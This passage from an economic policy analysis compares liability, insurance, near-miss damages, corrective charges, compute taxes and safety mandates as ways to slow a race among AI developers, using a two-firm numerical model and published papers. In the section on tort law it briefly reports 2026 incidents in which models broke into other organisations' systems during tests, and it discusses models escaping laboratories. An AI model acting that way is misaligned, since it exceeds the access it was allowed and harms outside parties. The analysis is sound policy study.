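- The developer has the money to pay them.
- The developer judges the risk correctly.

In a race, the argument also depends on a fifth premise, that a developer gains no more from speed than society does. This premise is false even if the other four are true.

### What fully paid damages achieve

In the two-firm example, a firm that caused a disaster would owe 100 to its rival and 200 to people outside the industry, so each unit of its speed would add 3 to the damages it expects to pay. If both firms could pay in full, each would bear all the harm from its own speed, and total speed would fall from 25 to 10, as calculated earlier.

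The efficient speed is 4. At a total speed of 10, a firm still earns 5 from adding one more unit, but 4.1 of that is prize money its rival loses. Society gains only 2 from the extra unit and bears costs of 5. Damages do not correct this, because a firm that wins customers by being faster doesn't owe its rival compensation for losing them.

Larger damages could bring total speed down to 4, but the firm responsible would have to pay 1,050 per disaster, three and a half times the harm it did to others. To set that figure, a court would need to know how much of a developer's gain from speed comes at its rivals' expense, which has little to do with the victims' losses.

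Both firms would be better off under full liability than in the race. Because the rule also slows its rival, each would earn 36.7 instead of 32.5, even though it would pay outsiders 10 on average. A firm that would oppose liability that applied only to itself might therefore accept it for the whole industry.

Gan does not model liability, but includes a similar case in which each laboratory takes into account all the hazard it adds. The chance of catastrophe in that case is still 33 percent. The hazard in the model covers only the laboratories' own losses, so making them pay damages for other people's losses would slow them further. But a catastrophe in the model destroys what every laboratory has, so none of them could pay damages afterwards.

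### Firms that cannot pay

Economists call people or firms judgment-proof if they cannot pay the damages they owe. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) used a model of accidents to study how such parties behave. A company with assets of $1 million that might do $50 million of damage has only $1 million to lose, so it has too little reason to be careful. In a later article on remedies, Shavell (2005) points out that judgment-proof parties also take part in the risky activity too often, which in an AI race means going too fast.

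In the two-firm example, a disaster destroys a firm's whole worth of 100, so it has nothing left to pay the 300 it owes in damages. The firm would lose everything even without liability, so the damages give it no further reason to take care, and total speed stays at 25. Liability therefore does least to prevent the worst disasters, since a company is more likely to survive a small accident and pay for it.

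In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks which AI companies could pay damages of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, because each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, but that most start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money if the disaster had not scared off their investors. The largest start-ups have grown much richer since then. But $20 billion is a limit on insurance, not an estimate of what an AI catastrophe would cost, so a company that could easily pay it might still be judgment-proof against a much larger loss.

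Trout concludes that companies' inability to pay for the harm they cause is a smaller problem than the race for market share, overconfidence, and the fact that safety research costs one company money but helps them all. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if the law made their companies hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. The two-firm example gives some support to this view, since even firms that pay in full for the harm they cause run at two and a half times the efficient speed.

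When a company goes bankrupt, its owners also lose its future profits. In a 2017 model that Trout discusses, Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric find that the prospect of this loss can make a firm more careful than is efficient if lawsuits are the main threat to its survival. If poor profits are the main threat, the firm takes even less care than it would because of the judgment-proof problem alone. A start-up that loses billions of dollars a year and fears being overtaken looks more like the second kind of firm.

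Evidence from other industries suggests that the judgment-proof problem is real. Trout cites work on environmental damage by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) and by Judson Boomhower (2019) as strong evidence of it. A large company can also make itself judgment-proof on purpose by moving its dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets.

### Compulsory insurance

A developer may be unable to pay for the harm after a disaster, so the law could require every developer to insure itself against the harm it might cause. If insurers charge more for more dangerous behaviour, each developer pays for its risk every year, whether or not a disaster happens.

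Suppose each firm in the example must carry 150 of insurance for disasters it causes, and its premium equals the claims the insurer expects. Each extra unit of speed then adds 1.5 to the premium. This raises the cost of one more unit to 3.5, and total speed falls to 14.3. The table shows how much the result depends on the way the insurer sets the premium.

| Cover per firm | Premium | Cost of one more unit of speed | Total speed |
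|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 | 25 |
| 150 | The same whatever the firm does | 2 | 25 |
| 150 | Half of both firms' expected claims | 2.75 | 18.2 |
| 150 | The firm's own expected claims | 3.5 | 14.3 |
| 300 | The firm's own expected claims | 5 | 10 |

A flat insurance premium raises money for victims but doesn't slow developers down. If two firms share claims equally, each pays for only half of the risk it adds. To charge each developer for all the risk it adds, an insurer has to observe how fast the developer is going and how dangerous that is, which is much harder than counting a driver's past accidents.

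Insurers cannot cover unlimited losses either, so the gap between what they can pay and what a disaster would cost is widest for the worst disasters. If a disaster cost outsiders 1,800 instead of 200, the efficient speed would fall to 0.95, and fully paid damages would bring total speed down to 2.4. But if insurers could still cover only 150 per firm, total speed would remain at 14.3.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes a deposit instead. In its model, a catastrophe hurts both developers equally, but only the one that deploys first would lose the deposit. In the earlier example, where each developer would lose 100 in a catastrophe, a developer that expected its rival to deploy would go first for any prize above 20. A deposit of 50 raises that threshold to 70, and a deposit of 200 raises it to 220, the level above which deployment benefits the two developers taken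 together.

The paper's "double liability rule" requires a deposit equal to the harm to both developers. The paper recommends the rule mainly for disasters that people would survive, because no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin. Smaller deposits would still help somewhat. The model does not include outsiders, so a deposit that also covered their losses would have to be larger than the rule requires.

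The formula also differs from the proposal. In the formula, the developer loses its deposit if the system turns out to be unsafe, but under the proposal it loses the deposit if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whatever happens next. The proposal uses this condition because nobody could collect the deposit after an existential catastrophe. The two conditions are equivalent only if the certifier can reliably tell safe systems from unsafe ones. Otherwise the deposit mainly enforces a certification requirement, and a developer whose certified system causes a disaster keeps its money.

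### When insurers improve precaution

Insurance can also make people less careful because somebody else pays for their accidents, an effect economists call moral hazard. In a 2025 article, Trout examines when insurers reduce accidents enough to outweigh this effect. Trout is listed as a contact at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.

He finds that insurers can help most when accidents are rare and very large and the victims are not customers. Customers can avoid a company with a reputation for dangerous products, but people outside the market have no such influence. Managers also tend to neglect rare disasters because they may have moved on before one happens, and a yearly premium makes the risk a cost they face now.

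The evidence on whether insurance improves safety is mixed. Boomhower's study of oil and gas drilling is Trout's main evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. Three large insurers could organise this more easily than millions of drivers. But Trout says such cooperation is the exception. Insurers have also underpriced risks to win business and helped clients hide information or satisfy formal requirements without becoming safer. The American programme for terrorism insurance charges nearly flat rates, and there is evidence that it has encouraged carelessness among insurers.

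The successes may not carry over easily to AI. Car insurers have millions of accidents to learn from, but an insurer of AI catastrophes would have almost none, so it would have to inspect laboratories and model how a disaster might happen. Trout thinks a specialist insurer that covered all the leading developers would have good reason to do this, because it would bear the losses whichever of them caused a disaster. It also would not have to worry that competitors would copy its research or win its clients by asking fewer questions.

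But premiums alone would not end the race. Trout notes that if an insurer did nothing but charge each developer its expected damages, the advantage of being first would be as large as before. The insurer can also pay for safety research, write safety rules, or refuse to cover a project. It has no stake in which client wins, so it has no reason to let one neglect safety to stay ahead. Trout expects this to set a minimum level of safety, though not necessarily the efficient one.

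He doubts that such an insurer will appear without legislation. Existing policies exclude many of the losses an AI catastrophe might cause, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, and cap the payout for a single event. He recommends that the law require cover only for catastrophic accidents and forbid developers from meeting the requirement through an insurer they individually own. A developer that insures itself this way has not passed the risk to anyone with a reason to inspect it.

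### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power offers a model for such a law. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes that AI developers take on the same kind of liability as the operators of American nuclear plants. It has three features:

- It is strict, so victims do not have to prove that the operator was careless.
- It is exclusive, so all claims go to one party, and its suppliers do not each need separate cover for the same accident.
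- It has a cap, so insurers know the most they could have to pay.

The law also requires operators to carry insurance. A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, provides the liability cover, and its engineers regularly inspect the plants. A separate insurer, owned by the utilities it covers, requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry supervises itself. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the utility's two most senior executives lost their jobs.

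Trout calls this regime a success, but it operated alongside a powerful regulator and a public deeply afraid of another accident, so it is hard to say how much of the industry's safety record is due to liability and insurance. Trout himself says that peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of regulation helped self-regulation work.

Some features of the nuclear regime also look less suitable for a race. Trout's later article describes premiums under the Price-Anderson Act, the nuclear liability law, as essentially flat. Flat premiums would leave the two firms in the example at 25. American utilities also mostly served separate territories when they built their plants, so a utility that finished its reactor first did not take a worldwide market from the others. The regime was therefore designed for an industry with a hazard externality but little competition to finish first.

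Trout suggests that a liability cap far above $200 billion would not make AI developers take more care and would only reduce how much they develop. That is a sensible objection to higher liability for nuclear plants, which supply useful electricity as long as they run safely. But in a race model, less development in a given time is itself a precaution, and firms are developing too much, so a cap that keeps premiums affordable may also keep the race going.

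For losses too large for private insurers, Trout proposes that the government act as the insurer and charge developers premiums based on risk. He acknowledges that the premium would in effect be a corrective tax, which a developer would pay even though no court could collect the damages.

### Damages for near misses

Courts could also hold developers liable for warning events, which do little harm but could easily have ended in disaster. In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed punitive damages for such events, meaning damages that exceed the harm done. The developer would then pay, while it still has money, for the disaster it risked. Trout's nuclear-style regime similarly covers events that "cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses".

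Suppose near misses in the two-firm example are ten times as common as disasters. Each unit of a firm's speed then adds 0.1 to its expected number of near misses. If the firm pays 30 for each near miss, each unit of speed raises its expected payment by 3, the same as if it could pay 300 for a disaster, so total speed is again 10. A firm worth 100 can afford to pay 30, so the judgment-proof problem disappears.

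The method works only if near misses are fairly common. In this example, they must be at least three times as common as disasters for a firm to be able to pay the damages for one. If they were only twice as common, the damages would have to be 150 each, more than a firm is worth. To bring total speed down to the efficient 4, damages would have to be 105 even with ten near misses for every disaster, which is slightly more than a firm could pay.

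A court would also have to estimate how many near misses occur for each disaster. If it awards 30 because it thinks there are ten, but there are really only five, total speed will be 14.3. If there are twenty, it will be 6.3. Nobody has reliable figures for AI, because there has been no catastrophe to compare the near misses with. Nuclear engineers can study how a particular failure might have led to a meltdown, but it is much less clear what else would have had to go wrong for an incident like the attack on Hugging Face to become a catastrophe.

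Developers could also respond by hiding near misses. The public learned of several of the 2026 incidents mainly because the companies disclosed them, and a company that owed heavy damages for each incident it disclosed might keep quiet. Near-miss damages therefore need either independent evaluators working inside the company or a much larger penalty for concealment. A developer might also learn to prevent the events that courts count as near misses without making a disaster less likely.

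*Strategic Preemption* predicts that warning shots will not slow a race, because they do not make winning less valuable. Damages would at least make the developer that caused a warning shot pay for the harm, but they would not change the value of winning either, which is why total speed in the example is 10 even when damages are set perfectly.

### Tracing, valuing and judging the harm

Courts would often struggle to establish who caused an AI disaster. If they could trace only half of the disasters in the two-firm example to the firm responsible, expected damages would halve, and total speed would be 14.3 even if the firms could pay. Tracing should be easier when a single laboratory loses control of its own system. Trout notes that it would be much harder if the harm came from interactions between many companies' AI agents.

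Courts may also award less than the full loss. Many American states cap punitive damages and damages for losses such as pain and suffering. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) reports that courts have awarded very different amounts for similar harms, and that only about half of the money from injury lawsuits reaches the victims, with most of the rest going to lawyers and administration. That is a serious failing if the aim is to compensate victims, but it matters less if the aim is to make developers take precautions, because their incentive depends on how much they pay and not on who receives it.

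Developers may also misjudge the risk. If both firms in the example thought the danger was half as great as it is, their total speed would be 16.7 instead of 10, even if they paid damages in full. Trout expects this error to be common among the leaders of a race, because the companies that least fear the technology invest the most in it. Compulsory insurance can correct much of the error, because the insurer bases the premium on its own estimate of the risk. With cover of 300 from an insurer that judged the risk correctly, the same firms would slow to a total speed of 11.1. Insurers also tend to charge more when they are unsure of a risk.

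### Whether tort law suits frontier development

Tort law, the law of wrongful injury, includes strict liability as well as negligence, under which a company pays only if it took less care than the law expects. Ball argues that tort law is the wrong tool for governing the development of the most advanced AI. He mainly worries that courts will hold developers responsible when their customers misuse AI. A telephone company does not pay for frauds that criminals commit by telephone, and an electricity company does not pay for crimes committed with a computer. AI may become just as basic a technology, and people could use it for almost anything that involves thought. Ball compares a developer to someone who finds a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence. If the owner were liable for everything the apes later did, nobody would sell the water.

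Ball also raises several practical objections. Lawyers sue whoever has the most money, so a company that merely supplied a model might have to pay for harm caused by another company's carelessly made product. Judges and juries without technical knowledge would write the first important standards, in whatever order cases arrived. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care providers and many others unable to buy affordable insurance. Ball fears one bad ruling could set back the American AI industry by far more than a month while it competes with China.

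These objections are strongest against broad liability for misuse. Ball accepts that a company should probably pay if its model escapes during testing and starts defrauding people. Such an escape resembles the danger in models of AI races, where speed itself makes an accident more likely. It also resembles what happened in 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The comparison with electricity is compatible with such a rule too, since Ball notes that a power company can be strictly liable if its badly maintained lines start a fire.

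A narrow form of strict liability would also leave juries less to decide. They would still have to determine whether an AI developer's system caused the harm and how large the loss was, but not how careful the developer should have been. If the law directed all such claims to the developer and capped them, as the nuclear regime does, insurers would find the risk easier to cover than the liabilities of the 1980s.

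Ball's point about delay depends on which companies are delayed. A ruling that stops one company lets the others take its lead, and a rule that binds only American companies may help Chinese ones. But if liability slows all the competitors, they keep their relative positions. This is why both firms in the two-firm example earn more under full liability than in the race.

A narrow rule, however, does not cover harm from misuse. If the main danger is that faster development gives criminals better weapons, liability for laboratory accidents will do little to reduce it. Ball would handle misuse through licensed private bodies that certify developers. A certified developer could not be sued over its customers' misuse unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

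### Negligence and the law in late 2026

Most American proposals rely on negligence, which has a weakness in a race. Courts in negligence cases usually ask whether the company took reasonable precautions, such as testing a system before using it. They are much less likely to ask whether the company should have been developing AI so quickly. A developer that does the expected tests can therefore race without owing anything for the danger its speed adds.

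A negligence rule would not hold firms to the efficient speed even if courts did judge speed. Suppose courts treated a firm as negligent if its speed exceeded 2, its half of the efficient total. In ordinary accident theory, a firm obeys such a standard because obeying is cheaper than paying damages. Here, a firm whose rival obeys does better by being negligent. It earns 47.5 if it obeys too, but 49.1 if it goes at 4.7 and pays for all the harm to others, because the extra speed wins it more of the prize.

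In the United States, tort law is mainly state law. Ball wrote in April 2025 that some form of liability almost certainly already applied to AI developers, though courts or legislatures still had to settle the details. He called liability America's default way of governing frontier development. California's SB 1047, the best-known attempt to write developers' duties into law, would have relied on negligence, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Dario Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would also keep negligence as the rule.

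The European Union has moved closer to strict liability, though only for products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for injuries and property damage caused by defects, even if they were not careless. Member states must apply it to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims of AI to prove fault.

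The revised directive will probably do little about the race. A victim still has to show that the product was defective, and the rules apply only once a company has put the product on the market or into service. They may therefore not cover a model that escapes from a laboratory during training, and its victims would then have to rely on each country's ordinary negligence law.

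## Charges on risky training

A corrective charge makes a developer pay, before any accident happens, for the danger it creates. Arthur Pigou argued for these charges in 1920, and governments have since applied them to tobacco and carbon emissions. In an AI race, the usual formula sets the charge too low, and it is hard to find something suitable to tax.

### The charge that restores the efficient speed

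The usual formula sets the charge equal to the harm an activity does to others. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) applies it to firms that replace workers with AI and so reduce demand for one another's products. With N firms, each already bears 1/N of the loss its automation causes, so the tax equals the rest.

In the two-firm example, the harm to others is 3 per unit of speed. A charge of 3 per unit therefore has the same effect as paying damages in full, and lowers total speed from 25 to 10.

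The charge must be 10.5 per unit of speed to bring total speed down to the efficient level of 4. At that level, one more unit earns a firm 12.5 (50/4) and costs it 2 before the charge, so the firm stops there only if it must pay the remaining 10.5 as a charge. Of this, 3 covers the harm to others. The other 7.5 is the difference between the firm's gain of 12.5 and society's gain of 5. The two gains differ because the firm counts 10.25 of prize money that it takes from its rival and ignores 2.75 of benefit that its speed brings to the rival and the public.

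| Charge per unit of speed | Total speed | Each firm's payoff, government keeps the money | Each firm's payoff, government returns the money | Society's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 32.5 | 32.5 | −60.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 31.7 | 46.7 | −3.9 |
| 10.5 | 4 | 26.5 | 47.5 | 7.7 |
| 48 | 1 | 15.5 | 39.5 | −5.0 |

The efficient charge would leave both firms worse off if the government kept the money, and better off if it returned the money to them. If the government split the revenue equally, a firm would get back half of the 10.5 it paid for another unit of speed, and total speed would settle at 6.9. Giving each firm what its rival paid avoids refunding a firm's own payments, so no firm can raise its refund by going faster.

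The contest looks even more important when the same calculation is done in Gan's model. Each laboratory would have to pay about 2.7 percent of everything it expects to gain for every month it saves, so that none would benefit from going slightly faster than under the best common rule. Only 0.17 percentage points of that charge come from the danger to the other laboratories, while 2.5 come from the contest. These figures leave out harm to people outside the industry, so the full charge would be higher.

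### Paying before the disaster

A charge due in advance largely avoids the judgment-proof problem. Liability would bring total speed down to 4 only if damages were 1,050 per disaster, which neither firm could pay. Each unit of speed carries a 1 percent chance of disaster, so a charge of 10.5 per unit gives a firm the same incentive. At the efficient speed each firm pays 21, while it still has the money. A start-up might have to borrow that sum against a prize it has not yet won, but it could not escape the charge by going bankrupt in the disaster.

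An advance charge also depends much less on what developers believe, because a firm that underestimates the danger still pays the same amount. The table compares the charge with strict liability, assuming firms could pay the damages.

| Firms' estimate of the danger | Total speed with damages of 1,050 per disaster | Total speed with a charge of 10.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 4 |
| Half the true danger | 7.4 | 4.2 |
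| No danger at all | 50 | 4.3 |

The charge works almost as well with firms that see no danger, because they misjudge only the risk to themselves. The regulator's estimate now matters more. If the regulator thought the danger was half as great as it is, and assumed that the firms agreed, it would set the charge at 6, and firms that judged the risk correctly would go at a total speed of 6.25.

### When a higher price for compute makes AI less safe

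A tax authority can't read a company's speed from its accounts, so it would have to tax something it can measure. The obvious candidate is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on. But a tax on all compute would fall on safety research and customer service as well as capability research, because laboratories use the same chips for all three. In Gan's model, a laboratory at full speed uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers.

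Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, worked out when such a tax would help. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. The formulas are

p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

Here X_p is the compute a developer uses for performance, p is the performance it achieves, X_s is the compute it uses for safety, and s is the odds that it does not cause a disaster. Odds of 9 mean a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster. A and B measure how productive the two uses of compute are. A 1 percent increase in X_p raises performance by about β percent, and a 1 percent increase in X_s raises the odds of safety by about α percent. When performance rises by 1 percent, the odds of safety fall by about θ percent.

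A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize if nobody causes a disaster, and every developer suffers a loss if there is a disaster. Each developer also pays for its compute.

When developers are identical, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. To see why, put the formula for performance into the formula for safety:

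s = (A/B^θ)·X_s^α·X_p^(−θβ)

If a higher price leads a developer to cut both uses of compute to the same fraction c of their previous levels, the odds of safety are multiplied by c^(α − θβ). Since c is below 1, the odds rise only if the exponent is negative, which requires θ to be greater than α/β.

If α and β are both one half for two developers, θ has to exceed 1. Each developer starts with odds of 9 to 1 of avoiding disaster, so the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 19 percent. A tax then makes both cut their compute for safety and for performance to a quarter. This halves performance and also halves safety work's contribution to the odds.

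If θ is 0.5, halving performance raises the odds by a factor of only 1.41, which doesn't make up for the lost safety work. The odds fall from 9 to 6.4, and the chance of disaster rises from 19 to 25 percent. If θ is 2, halving performance raises the odds fourfold. Even after the loss of safety work, the odds rise to 18, and the chance of disaster falls to 10 percent.

Real developers would not cut both uses by exactly the same proportion. To allow for this, Jensen and colleagues computed the Nash equilibrium for many combinations of parameters. They found the same dividing line but did not prove that it holds in general.

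Nobody knows which side of the line AI is on. θ is high if more capable systems are much harder to control, which is the usual fear about advanced AI. It can be low or even negative where customers refuse to buy unsafe products, as with self-driving cars. Jensen and colleagues suggest that cheaper compute might improve safety, citing a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew. That finding is weak evidence about systems that could cause a catastrophe, and they acknowledge that researchers know much less about how safety scales with compute than about how performance does.

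The difficulty comes from taxing both uses of compute. With the exponents above, the same formulas imply that a tax on performance compute alone would raise safety whenever θ is above zero, because developers would have no direct reason to cut safety work. But developers would then want to label as much training as possible as safety research, and inspectors would have to decide which runs qualified.

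Compute prices affect only safety in this model. An AI that arrives later is worth no less, so the result can't show whether a tax would bring developers to the efficient speed. The effects would be different if the government gave only one developer cheaper compute.

### How the effect depends on the number of firms

A tax also leaves developers with less to spend, which can matter as much as the change in price. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner on average. It also affects the chance of catastrophe if someone reaches artificial general intelligence, but this effect changes sign at the critical number of firms. Above that number, reaching artificial general intelligence has negative expected value.

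According to UChicago Harris's (2026) account of the research, extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms can spend more on safety alongside capabilities. A tax that shrank the budgets of a few large laboratories could therefore delay artificial general intelligence but make it more dangerous when it came. Whether the delay was worth the added danger would depend on what society could do with the extra time. In a more crowded industry, extra resources have the opposite effect on safety, which implies that the same tax would both delay artificial general intelligence and make it safer.

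A government considering a general tax on AI resources would need to know whether its industry has more or fewer competitors than the critical number. Wioletta Dziuda recommends limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. The argument applies to taxes that take resources from both safety and speed, so it is not a reason to avoid a charge on speed alone, especially if the government returns the money.

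Even the claim that more firms make a race more dangerous depends on the model. In Polborn (2025), an earlier paper by one of the same researchers, two competitors are enough to create the danger, and additional players reduce recklessness. All players choose the same level of activity in equilibrium, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are possible. A charge would therefore have little effect unless it changed that player's decision.

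### Developers who are too optimistic

A charge in advance worked well in the two-firm example even when firms underestimated the danger, because the government only wanted them to slow down. It works less well when the government wants developers to test a product on some people but not too many. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) studies this problem in a model with a single developer and no race.

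The developer can release an AI product to everyone at once or try it on a limited number of users first. The trial may reveal how much harm the product does, and the developer then decides whether to release it fully or withdraw it. Each use of the product harms everyone a little, including the developer, but the developer ignores the harm to others and is at least as optimistic about the harm as society is.

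Suppose nine households would each pay 10 for the product, and each sale is expected to do 2 units of harm to each household and to the developer. The total harm of 20 per sale is twice the benefit, so the product should not be sold. An unregulated developer would sell it, since it would receive 10 per sale and lose only 2. Charging the developer afterwards for the actual harm to the households would come to 18 per sale and make selling unprofitable. But a developer that expects only a quarter of the harm thinks it will pay 4.5 and lose another 0.5 itself, so it still sells.

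If the regulator instead sets the charge in advance from its own estimate, the developer must pay 18 per sale whatever it believes, so it withdraws the product. In general, the regulator can get the final decision right by charging nothing for products it considers beneficial and taking all the revenue from products it considers harmful.

The trial is harder to regulate with a charge. An optimistic developer thinks the results will probably be good, so it sees more value in a trial and wants a larger one. In one version of the model, where a trial with four times as many users is twice as likely to produce useful information, a developer that believes the ratio of benefits to costs is twice as high chooses a trial four times as large. A charge could correct this if the regulator knew what each developer believed. But optimistic developers would have to pay more, so every developer would have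 a reason to pretend to be pessimistic. A single rate gives the right incentive only on average, so each developer may still run a trial of the wrong size.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage approval rule. First, the regulator either allows a full release or limits the product to a trial with a maximum number of users. After seeing the trial's results, the regulator either allows a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model is optimistic enough to run a trial of the maximum size. The rule therefore achieves the best outcome for society, judged by society's estimate of the risks.

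Guerreiro and colleagues point out that a tax could achieve the same thing if it took all the revenue of any developer that departed from the efficient choice, but such a tax would effectively be a legal limit. They also show that charging developers in advance does not entirely remove the judgment-proof problem. If a charge cannot exceed a developer's revenue in the same period, charges after the harm fail at both the trial and the final decision. Charges in advance still lead to the right final decision, but the trial is generally too large because a developer with few sales can't be made to pay much.

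The model assumes that harm comes from people using the product and stops when the developer withdraws it, so it fits some AI risks better than others. A trial with customers would come too late to prevent an accident during training, and nobody can withdraw a system that has escaped. The regulator must also judge the harm well and resist pressure from the industry, which Guerreiro and colleagues call a significant risk. The model includes only one developer, so it cannot show how a rule would affect the race to win approval first.

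### Whether the first firm should pay more

The first developer to reach a new level of capability may create much more danger than the tenth, because nobody has seen such a system before and its arrival may also lead rivals to speed up. That suggests charging the leader more than those who follow. A fuel tax can treat all cars alike because the thousandth car on the road pollutes about as much as the first.

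Gan divides the hazard into two parts. Step hazard comes from training a more capable model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it accrues with each gain in capability. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it accrues every month. In the main scenario, the two contribute equally at full speed. A one-off charge on a training run suits step hazard, but something more like a monthly fee for operating a dangerous system would suit state hazard.

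The case for charging the leader more is strongest for step hazard, if followers can learn from what went wrong the first time. It is weaker if each developer's system is dangerous in its own way. Gan assumes that a catastrophe can start at any laboratory. Jensen and colleagues assume the same in their main version, but in another version only the winner can cause one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, all the danger comes from the most capable firm, so a follower that stayed behind would owe nothing.

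Charging the leader more would also make being first less attractive, as a corrective charge must do in a race. Each developer might wait for another to go first and pay. But a discount for followers helps them catch up, and a closer contest makes the leader take more risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' example with public capabilities, the leader would cut its safety level from 0.2 to 0.1 if the discount halved its margin over the runner-up.

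It seems reasonable to charge developers extra for advancing beyond the best existing system, and to charge every developer for the danger of operating its own system. To apply the extra charge, the government would have to judge before a training run whether it would produce the most capable model so far. Compute is an imperfect guide, since a developer with better methods can take the lead with less.

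### What a government could measure

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) examine what governments could tax to address various harms from AI. A good corrective tax falls on something that authorities can verify, that rises and falls with the harm, and that the taxpayer can reduce. None of the obvious candidates meets all three conditions when the harm is the danger of an AI race.

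| What the government taxes | What the tax covers | Main weakness in a race |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' use of AI models | Use of finished systems | Misses the training of new models |
| Compute bought from data centres | Training and customers' use | Firms can avoid it by building their own data centres |
| All data-centre compute, including firms' own | Training and customers' use | Also falls on safety research and work unrelated to AI |
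| Electricity used by data centres | Everything the data centres do | Developers can save energy without slowing down |
| Unusually high profits | Gains of the most successful firms | Hard to separate profits due to AI from other profits |

A tax on customers' use might even make the race slightly faster. Serving customers does nothing to advance capabilities, and it uses 45 percent of compute in Gan's full-speed scenario. If a tax made serving them less profitable, laboratories could use some of that compute for research instead.

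Electricity use is easy to measure because utilities already meter it. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. But a data centre that trains AI may also run ordinary websites, and its operator would pay the tax even if another company had ordered the training.

Taxing only training would target the danger more closely. Faivre and Cen think that when a harm is hard to reverse and arises in production, the tax should fall on production rather than later use. They also warn that a tax on all training would discourage the many companies that adapt existing models to their own purposes. A threshold could exempt small training runs, but developers would have a reason to keep each run just below it.

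A flat rate on training compute would also charge too little at the most dangerous time. In Gan's model, AI helps with AI research, so the same compute advances research ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the beginning. If a laboratory used a constant amount of compute, the tax it paid per unit of capability gained would fall to a tenth of its original level. At full speed, about three quarters of the danger falls in the last 3 of the 18 months, but a flat tax would collect only about a third of its revenue then. The rate should probably rise as models become more capable, but early training should not be exempt, because it brings the dangerous months closer.

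Profits are easier to measure than speed, and in a race a tax on exceptional profits can be corrective because it reduces the prize. Faivre and Cen say that such taxes are not usually corrective, because they don't put a price on a particular harm. In the two-firm example, a charge of 3 per unit of speed would bring total speed down to exactly 4 if the government also took 60 of the winner's prize of 82. The remaining 22 would give each firm just enough extra reason to go faster to offset the benefits to others that it ignores. The firms would dislike this combination, which would leave each of them with 11.5 if the government kept the money. The government would also have to collect most of the tax from a company that had just won the race, and Bova and colleagues worried that such a company might be powerful enough to refuse.

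Even with a good basis for the tax, the right rate is hard to set. It depends on the probability of a catastrophe and the harm it would do, which Faivre and Cen regard as inherently speculative, and on how strongly firms compete for the prize. A charge that is too high can also do harm. Jensen and colleagues mention a 2021 model by The Anh Han and colleagues in which taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk, but only taxes can hold back innovation too much. In the two-firm example, a charge of 48 would leave society slightly worse off than a charge of 3. Uncertainty about the right rate is also one of the main considerations in choosing between a charge and a cap.

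A tax has practical advantages over a new system of regulation. Governments already have auditors and the power to collect money, and the US Congress can pass tax laws through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The revenue could pay for the inspectors who would have to distinguish capability research from safety research. By comparison, federal appropriations for 2026 gave at most $10 million to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models for the government.

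## Mandated minimum precautions and how racing firms respond

A law can set a minimum amount of safety work or a speed cap instead of putting a price on danger. A safety minimum makes each step forward less dangerous but lets a firm take as many steps as it likes.

The difference matters because a firm whose work has become safer has less reason to go slowly. Economists call this an offsetting response. Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975, when he argued that American drivers had cancelled out the benefit of compulsory car safety features by driving less carefully.

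### Safety rules and speed caps in the two-firm example

Suppose the law requires tests that cost nothing and halve the danger of each unit of speed. If the two firms kept their total speed at 25, the chance of disaster would fall from 25 to 12.5 percent. But each firm's expected loss from disaster for one more unit of speed also falls, from 1 to 0.5. Development still costs 1, so the total cost of that unit falls from 2 to 1.5, and the firms raise their total speed to 33.3. The chance of disaster is then 16.7 percent, so the faster race undoes a third of the improvement.

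Some extra speed is justified when a technology becomes safer. Here the efficient total speed rises from 4 to 6.7. But the firms were already going much too fast, and they speed up by more than this increase.

Real tests cost money. If compliance adds 1 to the cost of each unit of speed, total speed falls to 20 and the chance of disaster falls to 10 percent.

| Rule | Cost to a firm of one more unit of speed | Total speed | Chance of disaster | Society's payoff |
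|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 25 | 25% | −60.6 |
| Tests halve the danger and cost nothing | 1.5 | 33.3 | 16.7% | −29.9 |
| Tests halve the danger and cost 1 per unit of speed | 2.5 | 20 | 10% | −20.1 |
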